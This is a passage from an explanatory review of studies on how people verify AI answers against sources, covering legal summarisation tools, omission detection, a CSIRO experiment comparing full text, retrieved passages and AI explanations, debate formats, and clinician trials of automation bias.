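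Afterwards, the same people read a third judgment as a PDF and questioned the DeepSeek chatbot about it for five to eight minutes. The chatbot session always came last and used a different case, so it cannot establish which tool is better. One participant could not think what to ask without knowing "which points were important". Another found that the chatbot gave a quick outline but might leave out details, and described returning to the PDF as "examining whether the AI's answer was true, not actively analyzing the case". The answers did not show where each statement appeared in the PDF, so checking one could mean going through the document again.

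Participants rated the plain PDF easiest to verify, at 5.5 out of 7, ahead of JudgmentLens at 4.6 and the chatbot at 3.6. Yet 13 of the 16 ranked JudgmentLens first for finding supporting text efficiently. Both results can hold because JudgmentLens helps readers find the source text faster, while someone reading only the judgment PDF has no AI interpretation to check.

### Whether these designs reveal omissions

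Omissions may be more common than hallucinations in AI summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI summaries of patient records in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. Legal summaries may differ, but a deposition contains at least as much material that a summary could omit.

Like citations, highlights that show support for a summary don't reveal what it omits. *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (2024) notes that omissions "leave nothing to be noticed in the summary itself". Starting from the source helps a little. In Traceable Text, holding down a key highlights every source passage linked to the summary, so the unmarked text is what the summary left out. This is practical for a 300-word note, but in a long transcript nearly everything would be unmarked. The lighter shades of the Thomson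 Reuters heat map narrowed the search for omissions, and the editors found details there worth adding, but only in passages that had received some of the model's attention.

JudgmentLens instead always shows the same categories, so a reader who would never think to ask about rejected evidence sees a place for it in the table. This should help with foreseeable omissions, but an item the model failed to extract would be missing from every view.

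The deposition prototype's list of missing facts addresses the problem most directly. Research on clinical notes supports the method but also shows that it can miss many omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made pairs of notes that differed by one error and asked AI judges to score them. When the error was an added or altered statement, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs. When it was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Listing the facts in the consultation first, then checking each against the note, worked better. One version of this method caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. Even the second version missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions, so an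 empty list of missing facts does not prove that a summary is complete.

A summary is supposed to leave out most of the transcript, so a lawyer given a long list of missing facts also needs to know which ones matter. Farzi and colleagues suggest letting users mark facts as vital but have not built this. AI cannot yet reliably make that judgment for them. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same details without written criteria, the models agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

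Lin and colleagues instead trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in the notes clinicians would cover in their own summaries. Their system checks the 100 highest-ranked sentences against an AI summary and shows the ones the summary leaves out. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten of these warnings for each of 25 summaries. An average of 5.6 warnings per summary pointed to omissions that at least one clinician considered meaningful, compared with 3.3 when GPT-5-mini judged which sentences were important. A legal version would need data like Thomson Reuters' 800,000 cases with editors' summaries. However, it would flag the kinds of facts that editors usually include, and might miss an unusual fact that decides a case.

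Users also have to act on the warnings. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that uses red cards to show relevant claims an AI answer omits, and a bar to show the share it includes. In a study using Gemini 2.5 Pro, 26 NASA researchers and engineers edited AI drafts about four papers on Mars exploration, once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary highlighted sources. They trusted the model less with PaperTrail (3.7 out of 7, compared with 4.2), but kept about as much of the AI's text. They also found PaperTrail harder to use.

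The researchers measured how many words participants changed, so adding one vital claim that had been omitted would have barely changed the result. Participants also had only about twenty minutes per task, and a new question could take 90 seconds to answer. One participant said the time limit made them depend on the AI more and spend less time checking its results.

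## Full text, retrieved passages or an AI explanation: one experiment

A tool can accompany an AI answer with a highlighted passage, the whole document, or a few AI-written sentences on why the answer is right. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared all three in an experiment at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The participants were members of the public reading about wildlife, but unlike the trials with law students, the experiment included known errors and recorded how people judged them.

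### How the experiment worked

The task was data extraction, in which an AI reads documents and fills in a table of facts about them. Participants saw tables for three popular science articles. Each table had five entries: the location of the study, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. Participants marked each of the 15 entries right or wrong and rated how sure they were.

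GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025, wrote the answers. One of the researchers checked all 15 and found them accurate. To get incorrect answers, the team gave the same model the same articles and asked for answers that were plausible but wrong, then edited these to match the correct ones in format and detail. One article was about the capercaillie, a large grouse that lives in Scotland. These are three of its five pairs of correct and incorrect answers, slightly shortened.

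| Entry | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location | Scotland | Alberta, Canada |
| Technology | Motion-activated cameras | Drones with thermal cameras |
| Main finding | Leaving carrion for predators cut nest predation from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130% | Leaving food for predators raised breeding success by 35% and cut predator sightings by 70% |

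On average, 30% of the answers a participant saw were wrong. The 162 participants, all Americans recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, formed three groups of 54. A button beside each answer opened a different kind of support in each group:

- **Full text:** the article as a PDF, which participants could search and scroll through.
- **Passages:** the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer and the name of the entry, chosen by the BM25 search method.
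- **AI explanation:** a text by GPT-OSS-20B, which had read the article and had instructions to justify the answer.

People who had passages or an explanation could not open the full article. The researchers excluded articles for which a participant had barely used the support or had finished in under 30 seconds, and they replaced participants who did this more than once. The results therefore describe only people who look at the support they get.

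### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

| Group average | Full text | Passages | AI explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Confidence in own judgements (out of 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

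The explanation cut the time by almost half, and the differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance (first two rows). But the explanation group accepted 86.5% of the answers (third row), whereas a perfect judge would have accepted only the 70% that were right. A designer who looked only at the first two rows might well choose the explanation and miss this problem.

Acceptance and accuracy together show which mistakes each group made. Let *w* be the share of answers that are wrong, *x* the share that are wrong and accepted, and *y* the share that are right and accepted.

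1. Acceptance is *a* = *x* + *y*.
2. A judgement is correct if the person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, so accuracy is *c* = *y* + (*w* − *x*).
3. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *a* − *c* = 2*x* − *w*, so *x* = (*a* − *c* + *w*) / 2.
4. Dividing by *w* gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted: (*a* − *c* + *w*) / 2*w*.

With 30% of answers wrong, the share of wrong answers that participants accepted is (*a* − *c* + 0.3) / 0.6. For the explanation group, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.595, or about 60%.

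| Reconstructed from the group averages | Full text | Passages | AI explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error detection rate | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted, per 100 answers | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Right answers rejected, per 100 answers | 6 | 11 | 1 |

These figures are estimates and do not appear in the paper. They are based on 30% of each person's 15 answers being wrong, which would be 4.5 answers. Using four or five instead changes the detection rates by less than four percentage points. The paper's chart of accuracy on the wrong answers and the accompanying tests show the same pattern. The explanation group did significantly worse than the full-text group, by 1.18 standard deviations, and worse than the passage group, by 1.78.

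Overall accuracy was similar because the explanation group missed many more errors but rejected hardly any right answers. For a lawyer, accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because it can put a false statement before a court rather than just waste some time. On the reconstructed figures, passages do better than the full text if a missed error is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a needless rejection, even without counting the time passages save. The explanation does better than the full text only if a missed error is at most about half as bad as a needless rejection.

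People worked faster with the explanation, but they did not seem to catch errors any faster. Dividing the time spent by the number of errors caught gives roughly 207 seconds per error with the full text, 136 with passages and 209 with the explanation. This comparison is rough because the published times cover only correct judgements, but it suggests that people with explanations were faster mostly because they checked less.

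Participants given AI explanations trusted the AI that had written the answers more than the other groups did. They did not report lower confidence, and they did not trust the explanations more than the other groups trusted the PDF or the passages. Across all participants, those who trusted the answering AI more also accepted more of its answers. Participants completed the questionnaire after the task, so trust may not have been the cause. Irons and colleagues suggest that participants who had accepted most of the answers may have then concluded that the AI was accurate.

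### Short facts and synthesised answers

Irons and colleagues also split the answers into short facts (the location and the technology) and synthesised answers, which were lists or summaries (the threats, the main finding and the recommended actions). They had not planned to test this split, so the results are preliminary.

For short facts, the kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy. For synthesised answers, people with the full text were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. The explanation group accepted far more synthesised answers than the other groups, and the passage group accepted the fewest.

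A list of threats may draw on several parts of an article, and three paragraphs may not cover them all. A reader who finds support for two threats out of three could reasonably reject the answer, even if it is right. Readers given an explanation may have been more tempted to accept its verdict when the answer was harder to check. That would fit the rule that people check less when checking takes more effort.

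Legal work has both kinds of answer. The end date of a lease is a short fact, while a summary of when a landlord may keep a deposit could depend on a statute, an exemption and several decisions. Three good passages might be enough to check the date, but three good passages about the deposit might leave out the exemption.

### Finding the evidence or giving the verdict

Irons and colleagues explain their results with an older distinction from research on automation, between automating only the search for information and also automating the decision. The retrieved passages automated only the search, while the AI explanation also recommended a verdict. Automating the search usually helps people, but automating the decision brings new risks, because people who no longer work through the evidence know less about the situation and are slower to notice a mistake.

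The results fit this account, but the explanations differed from the passages in other ways that could have had the same effect. Participants had read that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but the same model wrote both the answers and the explanations, and it had instructions to justify the answers. Anyone who took the explanation for an independent check had a good reason to follow it. People in this group also had no source text, so they could catch an error only if the explanation revealed it or they already knew enough to spot it.

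When asked to justify a wrong answer, the model occasionally explained why it was wrong, and the researchers kept these explanations in the experiment. Since the group accepted about 98% of right answers, its members may have just followed whatever the explanation concluded. If so, the 40% detection rate would mostly reflect how often the explanation contradicted the wrong answer, and participants would have caught almost no errors themselves.

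The errors were probably easier to catch from a passage than real legal errors would be. An article about Scottish grouse is unlikely to place the study in Alberta, so a reader who sees the relevant paragraph can reject that answer immediately. By contrast, a reader had to understand the passage to notice that Westlaw's assistant had reversed the holding of *Robers*. The 81% detection rate therefore supports the conclusion that passages work better than this kind of explanation more strongly than it supports any estimate of how many errors a lawyer would catch with them.

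Some designers want the system to give no verdict. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes evaluative AI, in which the system presents evidence for and against several possibilities and the user decides. A tool for examining skin lesions might rule out unlikely conditions, then list the evidence for and against melanoma and two other diagnoses. A legal version could set out the authorities on each side of the deposit question without saying which side should win.

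### Explanations with the source beside them

Legal products often show an explanation and its sources together. Irons and colleagues did not test this combination, but two fact-checking studies did, with different results.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to each judge whether 20 claims were true. Half were false, and all came from a collection written by people to be hard to verify. Five groups of 16 each saw a different version: the claim alone, or the claim with ten Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation by GPT-3.5, both of these, or arguments for and against it. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and its explanations reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table splits every group's results by whether GPT-3.5's verdict on the claim was right, even for groups that never saw that verdict.

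| What people saw | Accuracy where GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people judged claims less accurately than with no help at all. Their accuracy on those claims was 35% with the explanation alone and 43% with the passages added, a difference that could be chance. With the passages alone, it was 54%. Participants did spend time on the passages when they had both kinds of support, taking 2.7 minutes per claim, compared with 2.5 with the passages alone and 1.0 with the explanation alone.

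*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), the more recent study, had more encouraging results. In it, 208 crowdworkers decided whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight claims or do more research, and all of them could open two evidence documents on the same screen. They used the wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time when the AI explained its verdict and 35.5% of the time when it didn't, a difference that was not significant. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

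Even so, the explanations reduced reading. Of the people who got no explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 57% of those who got one. The task may also have made caution easier, because people with doubts could choose more research without deciding that the AI was wrong. Participants in the study by Si and colleagues had to answer true or false.

Explanations worked much better in a study where people had everything they needed to check the reasoning. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. An AI suggested an answer to each, and four of the suggestions were wrong. With GPT-5's explanations, students replaced a wrong suggestion with the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% when they saw only the suggestion.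 They also accepted 89.2% of the right suggestions with explanations, compared with 62.5% without them.

An LSAT question contains all the facts its answer depends on, so a student can check each step of an explanation against the text. This worked less well with visual puzzles, where people given a written explanation by Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from only 16.2% of wrong suggestions. That was the lowest rate in the comparison, although the differences between groups could be due to chance. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal arguments are hard to translate into shapes, but note that the studies also used different models.

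These results fit Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps when it makes the answer easier to verify. An AI's account of how a contract clause applies to a client is similar to an LSAT explanation if the lawyer has the clause on screen. An account of a decision the lawyer has not opened is closer to what the explanation group had in the CSIRO experiment.

### Arguments on both sides

A possible remedy for an overly persuasive one-sided explanation is to have the AI argue against its answer as well. In the study by Si and colleagues, this raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims that the model got right, because readers could no longer simply accept its verdict.

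Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. The two-sided version gains 21 points on wrong verdicts and loses 14 on right ones, so if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, it is better only when the AI is wrong more than 40% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the threshold falls to about 6%. A lawyer preparing a court filing could therefore benefit from two-sided arguments even with a fairly accurate tool. Retrieved passages still did about as well as the two-sided arguments on wrong verdicts and slightly better on right ones.

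Readers mostly chose the side they found more convincing, which is risky when a model can argue well for something false. One false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins. GPT-3.5's argument against the claim correctly put him fifth, but its argument in favour also cited Wikipedia and repeated that he was third, so readers would have needed the article itself to settle the matter. In other cases, both arguments reached the same conclusion because the model failed to argue the side it had been given. That is a useful clue, but it would appear less often with a model that was better at arguing its assigned side.

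*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested the idea on answers that people could hardly check. High school graduates, in groups of 25, judged AI answers to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
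| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

This study reports both acceptance and accuracy, so we can also use it to test the formula above. The formula gives acceptance rates for wrong answers of 57.7% with the one-sided arguments and 46.9% with the two-sided arguments, almost exactly the published figures.

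People who saw the two-sided arguments detected 53% of the wrong answers, the highest rate, compared with 42% for those who saw the one-sided arguments. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap could be due to chance. The two-sided arguments and, to a lesser extent, the reasoning summary led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones than when they saw the answer alone. Palod and colleagues write that only the two-sided arguments did this, which contradicts their own figures.

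A more elaborate version has two AIs debate while a person asks them questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared this with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong side about half the time. Human judges assessed claims about COVID-19, and both formats used GPT-4o with reference sources. Judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after hearing the single adviser. The paper's counts imply that when the adviser was wrong, judges reached the right answer only 37% of the time, close to the 40% reconstructed for the CSIRO explanations.

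Sessions took about 11 minutes per claim. At that pace, checking the 18 or so claims in one of GPT-5's answers about the GDPR would take more than three hours, so a debate makes sense only for the few points a case depends on.

Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether hearing two sides helps people choose the right answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), people chose wrongly in 12% of debates and 22% of sessions with one adviser. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), they were right 78% of the time with AI debaters and 80% with a single AI, no real difference. With humans in those roles, they were right 84% of the time with debaters and 74% with a single adviser. The AI debaters quoted less than half as much evidence from the source as the human debaters did, and often repeated the same quotations. An opposing argument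 seems to help mainly when it includes evidence the reader would not otherwise have seen.

### Whether professionals would do better

None of these experiments tested professionals checking their own work. Irons and colleagues expect that professional data curators might be less willing to accept an explanation, because they care about the result and know how the source documents are organised. A smaller study by Cohen and colleagues, in which 27 students solved visual puzzles before seeing the AI's answer, offers some indirect support. When the AI disagreed, the students who had been least confident switched to its answer 81.8% of the time, and the most confident 35.9%.

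Confidence helps people reject wrong answers, but it can also make them reject right ones. People may lack that confidence in unfamiliar fields, where the lawyers interviewed by Han and colleagues found AI most useful.

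## Physicians shown AI answers with citations

The dermatology study *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing professionals checking an AI answer against its sources. In it, 46 physicians gave their own answers before and after seeing an AI's answer and the passages it cited. They also had to judge whether each passage supported the AI's answer, so the results show both whether the AI helped and what physicians do after checking its sources.

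### The system and the task

The researchers built a retrieval system called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a standard textbook. One language model decides whether the passages found so far are enough to answer the question, and if not, it searches again, for up to three rounds. Another model then receives the ten best passages, chooses an answer and lists the passages it used. The study with physicians used Llama-4 Scout, an open model from 2025, for this last step. The researchers chose it because a clinic could run it on its own computers and keep patient data there.

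Retrieval barely improved the strongest model tested, GPT-5, which answered 92.7% of exam-style questions correctly without CORA and 93.0% with it. For a model this accurate, the main reason to show sources is to let readers check its answers against them.

Each physician worked through 16 multiple-choice questions in the same order of steps:

1. The physician answered the question alone.
2. The physician saw CORA's choice with the passages it cited, and marked each one "Supports" or "Does not support".
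3. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

CORA chose an option without explaining it, so the passages were the only support shown for its answer. A model that was not given CORA's choice highlighted the sentences relevant to the question. The names of the guidelines and the textbook were hidden so that their reputation could not influence the physicians.

The physicians came from 21 countries. All but three had finished their specialist training, 20 of them at least ten years earlier. Their invitations did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong. The errors were CORA's own, which makes them more realistic than errors invented by researchers. Other conditions were favourable, because the researchers used only questions for which CORA rated its evidence as sufficient, under half of the full set, and left out any with more than five cited passages.

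### What happened to 736 answers

| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right alone | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong alone | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and only one got worse.

The physicians would have scored higher still if they had copied CORA's answer every time. The paper's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews several other trials, physicians working with a chatbot have not reliably outperformed the chatbot alone.

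Chanda and colleagues separated responses to right advice from responses to wrong advice, using two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Both count only decisions in which following or ignoring the advice could change the result.

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of correct advice that people adopt when their own answer was wrong. The physicians adopted it in 110 of 171 cases, or 64.3%.
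- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of wrong advice that people resist when their own answer was right. The physicians resisted it in 31 of 48 cases, or 64.6%.

Ideally, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would both be 100%. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who ignores it scores the reverse. The physicians did neither, so they were distinguishing good advice from bad to some extent.

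Relative self-reliance differs from the error detection rate because it leaves out people who were already wrong. In 44 decisions, both the physician and CORA were wrong at first, and the counts imply that none of these decisions ended up right. Some of those physicians may have rejected CORA's answer and kept a different wrong one, so the error detection rate cannot be calculated. It is still possible to calculate how good and bad advice affected accuracy.

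| Reconstructed from the paper's counts | Decisions | Right alone | Right after seeing CORA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORA was right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| CORA was wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |

Wrong advice therefore hurt about as much as right advice helped, but the average rose because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong. Of the 23 answers that physicians changed from right to wrong, 17 followed wrong advice. In the other six, CORA had agreed with the physician's correct answer, and the paper does not explain why the physician changed it.

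### When a citation seemed to support the answer

The physicians' ratings of the passages divide these results sharply.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct advice adopted by physicians who had been wrong | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Wrong advice resisted by physicians who had been right | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

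When CORA gave a wrong answer and physicians found no support for it, they almost always kept their own answer, which is how citations are meant to work. When a passage seemed to support the wrong answer, they gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases. When CORA was right but physicians found no support for its answer, they kept their own wrong answer in 33 of 50 cases.

Three physicians each rated the same 192 questions, which makes it clearer how far judgements of support can be trusted. For these questions, an answer counts as supported if at least two of the three physicians found a supporting citation.

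| Reconstructed from the published percentages | CORA right | CORA wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | 143 | 11 |
| Not supported | 25 | 13 |

A reviewer who accepted every answer that seemed supported and rejected the rest would catch 13 of the 24 wrong answers, an error detection rate of 54%, but would miss the other 11 and reject 25 right answers. Accepting all 192 answers would produce more correct judgements (168 compared with 156) but catch no errors. The check is still worth making if a missed error is more than about twice as bad as a needless rejection, as it would be in most clinics and courts.

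### How a passage can support the wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues think the danger comes from passages that cover the right disease and drug but lack the specific evidence needed for a correct answer.

For example, a hypothetical question might describe a pregnant woman with severe inflammatory acne and list doxycycline, an antibiotic that doctors generally avoid in pregnancy, among the options. The AI chooses doxycycline and cites a genuine guideline passage that recommends it for inflammatory acne. The warning about pregnancy is in another chapter, which the search did not retrieve. A physician who had correctly chosen another option might then conclude that she had misremembered the guideline.

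The passage supports the statement that doxycycline treats acne, but not the statement that this patient should take it. To see this, the physician has to compare the passage with the facts of the case, then consider what the rest of the guideline might add. A lawyer shown only the general rule in *Marlow* would have the same problem.

Chanda and colleagues' claim that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer is too strong, because a textbook or an exam's answer key can be out of date. Some physicians may have read a passage correctly and followed it to an answer that was marked wrong. Judging more carefully whether the source supported the answer would not have helped such physicians, but checking whether the source was still current might have.

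The researchers suggest testing remedies that include an explicit check before anyone can revise an answer. The physicians in this study already did something very similar, since they had to rate every cited passage before they could change their answers. Asking whether a passage supports the answer was evidently not enough. A more specific question might work better, such as which sentence rules out the physician's first answer.

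### Whether the citations caused the mistakes

According to the abstract, citations "created an important asymmetry" in how physicians used the advice. The study cannot establish that citations caused the asymmetry, because the researchers did not control which citations seemed supportive; the physicians judged that themselves after seeing CORA's answer.

A physician who was unsure of her own answer might be more likely both to read an ambiguous passage as support and to switch. Or she might first decide that CORA was right and then rate its passages as supporting its answer. The instructions above every rating told physicians to judge support separately from correctness, but people may not be able to do that. In either case, the rating would predict the switch without having caused it. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this and propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers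 with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, and no passages.

The two figures for resistance, 34.8% and 92.0%, are also based on only 23 and 25 decisions. Their 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% and 79% to 100%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. However, those intervals allow for differences between physicians but not between questions. Three physicians answered many of the same questions, so a few especially misleading questions could account for most of the 15 abandoned answers.

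Every physician saw citations, so nobody knows how often they would have resisted CORA's answer without them. They might have resisted it more often because it would have looked less well founded, or less often because they could not have discovered that the sources failed to support it. Earlier research that Chanda and colleagues cite found that even randomly chosen citations raised non-experts' reported trust, but it did not measure their behavior.

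There is some reason to doubt that physicians improved simply because they got a second look at each question. All 110 corrections came when CORA was right. If second thoughts had produced many of them, physicians should also have corrected a few of the 44 decisions in which both they and CORA were wrong, but they corrected none. This also means that no physician found the right answer in the cited passages in those cases.

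*Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) reports a trial comparing UroBot, a chatbot that linked to its sources, with ordinary ChatGPT. Thirty urologists assessed both on ten cancer cases and rated UroBot's sources as verifiable 84% of the time, compared with 35% for ChatGPT. UroBot's recommendations were also correct more often (73% compared with 50%), so the trial could not isolate the effect of the links. It also didn't measure whether urologists caught UroBot's mistakes. Being able to verify answers helps only if people then reject the wrong ones, which the dermatologists often failed to do.

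### Trials with planted errors

Other researchers have deliberately inserted errors into AI advice to compare the same cases with and without the errors. These trials measure how much wrong advice worsens the judgments of people with medical training, although they did not show clinicians the source passages behind the advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 participants had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary medical resources. Half received sound recommendations for all six cases, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of them.

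Physicians offered only sound advice named the correct diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those offered some flawed advice. The second figure is an average across cases with flawed and sound advice. If both groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the second group would have been right in only about 62% of the flawed ones. This may still understate the harm to physicians who read the flawed advice, because consulting it was optional. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

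The trial shows that training does not make physicians immune to AI errors, but it cannot show whether training helps, because all the physicians had taken the course. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that AI support may bring larger benefits when physicians have had such training. That could be true even if the training offers little protection against errors, since it could help physicians use correct advice without helping them spot mistakes.

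Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning display in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In this trial, 72 physicians, again with AI training, diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each score was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

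Physicians with the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because the display added almost no work. But the physicians may not have examined the advice more closely. They could simply have followed the traffic light, in which case the benefit would disappear whenever the three models also missed the error. The physicians also received both parts of the display together, so we can't tell from the trial whether the general accuracy figure contributed.

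Explanations do not seem to solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm.

### Half of the wrong advice accepted

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured the error detection rate directly in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. They recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through an online panel, which did not verify their credentials. Each person accepted or rejected 21 recommendations about short fictional cases, 11 of them deliberately wrong.

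Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, so the error detection rate was 50%. They also did not accept 16.5% of the correct ones. Participants did not record 50 decisions in time, and these figures count those decisions as rejections. Without them, the detection rate is 48%.

This is a poor result given how much warning people had. After each case, they learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost points, so they could see that the AI was wrong about half the time. Yet 41% accepted the first wrong recommendation, which came fifth in the sequence, and the average acceptance rate across all wrong recommendations was higher. The cases differed, so the higher average doesn't mean that people became less careful, but the feedback did not teach them to catch most errors.

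Half the participants had 45 seconds per case and half had no limit, but the two groups accepted almost the same share of wrong recommendations (50.5% and 49.5%). The comparison is rough because the groups saw different sets of cases. Still, it would make sense for time to matter little when there was nothing to open and check. Participants had only the description of the patient, the recommendation and their own knowledge, and most were nurses, who do not usually make such diagnoses.

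On average, people trusted the wrong recommendations less, by 0.77 points on a seven-point scale. Some apparently doubted the advice but accepted it anyway, although the averages do not establish whether the same people did both.

### Dermatologists who rarely changed their minds

Physicians don't always accept too much advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) used the same two measures as Chanda and colleagues and got nearly the opposite result. They asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin lesions, first alone and then with a rating from an AI they described as 80% accurate. The AI was an image classifier, not a chatbot, and gave a number without reasons or sources.

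| | Physicians with CORA | Dermatologists with the image classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative AI reliance | 64.3% | 10.0% |
| Relative self-reliance | 64.6% | 85.6% |

The dermatologists resisted most of the wrong advice, but mainly because they hardly responded to any advice. Judged by relative self-reliance alone, they would look much more careful than the physicians who used CORA, but their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point with the AI.

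Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. Multiple-choice questions offer no undecided position, but the dermatologists answered by moving a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", and positions near the middle counted as wrong. If correct advice moved a dermatologist from fairly sure that a malignant lesion was benign to undecided, the score did not change.

Even so, the contrast fits the idea that a number alone gives an expert little reason to reconsider, while a relevant guideline passage gives a strong one. If so, citations would persuade experts more than numbers do, whether the answer is good or bad. The two studies differ in too many other ways to test this.

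### Experience

More experienced clinicians generally seem harder to mislead, but none of the studies found that experience fully protected them. The largest differences between experience levels come from a pre-chatbot experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

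| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would miss how much more vulnerable its junior staff were to incorrect suggestions. Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

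Choudhury and colleagues found that clinicians with more than ten years' experience showed a larger gap in trust between right and wrong recommendations. That analysis was exploratory and measured trust, so it doesn't show that they rejected more errors. Küper and colleagues found that more experienced participants relied less on both correct and incorrect advice, but the effect was tiny. Experience may therefore make people better at recognising errors, which would help them check AI answers, but it may also make them harder to persuade even when the advice is correct.

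Physicians who used CORA improved at every level of experience, but the paper does not break down the 48 cases of wrong advice by experience, and each group would have too few cases to compare.

### Drafted replies to patients

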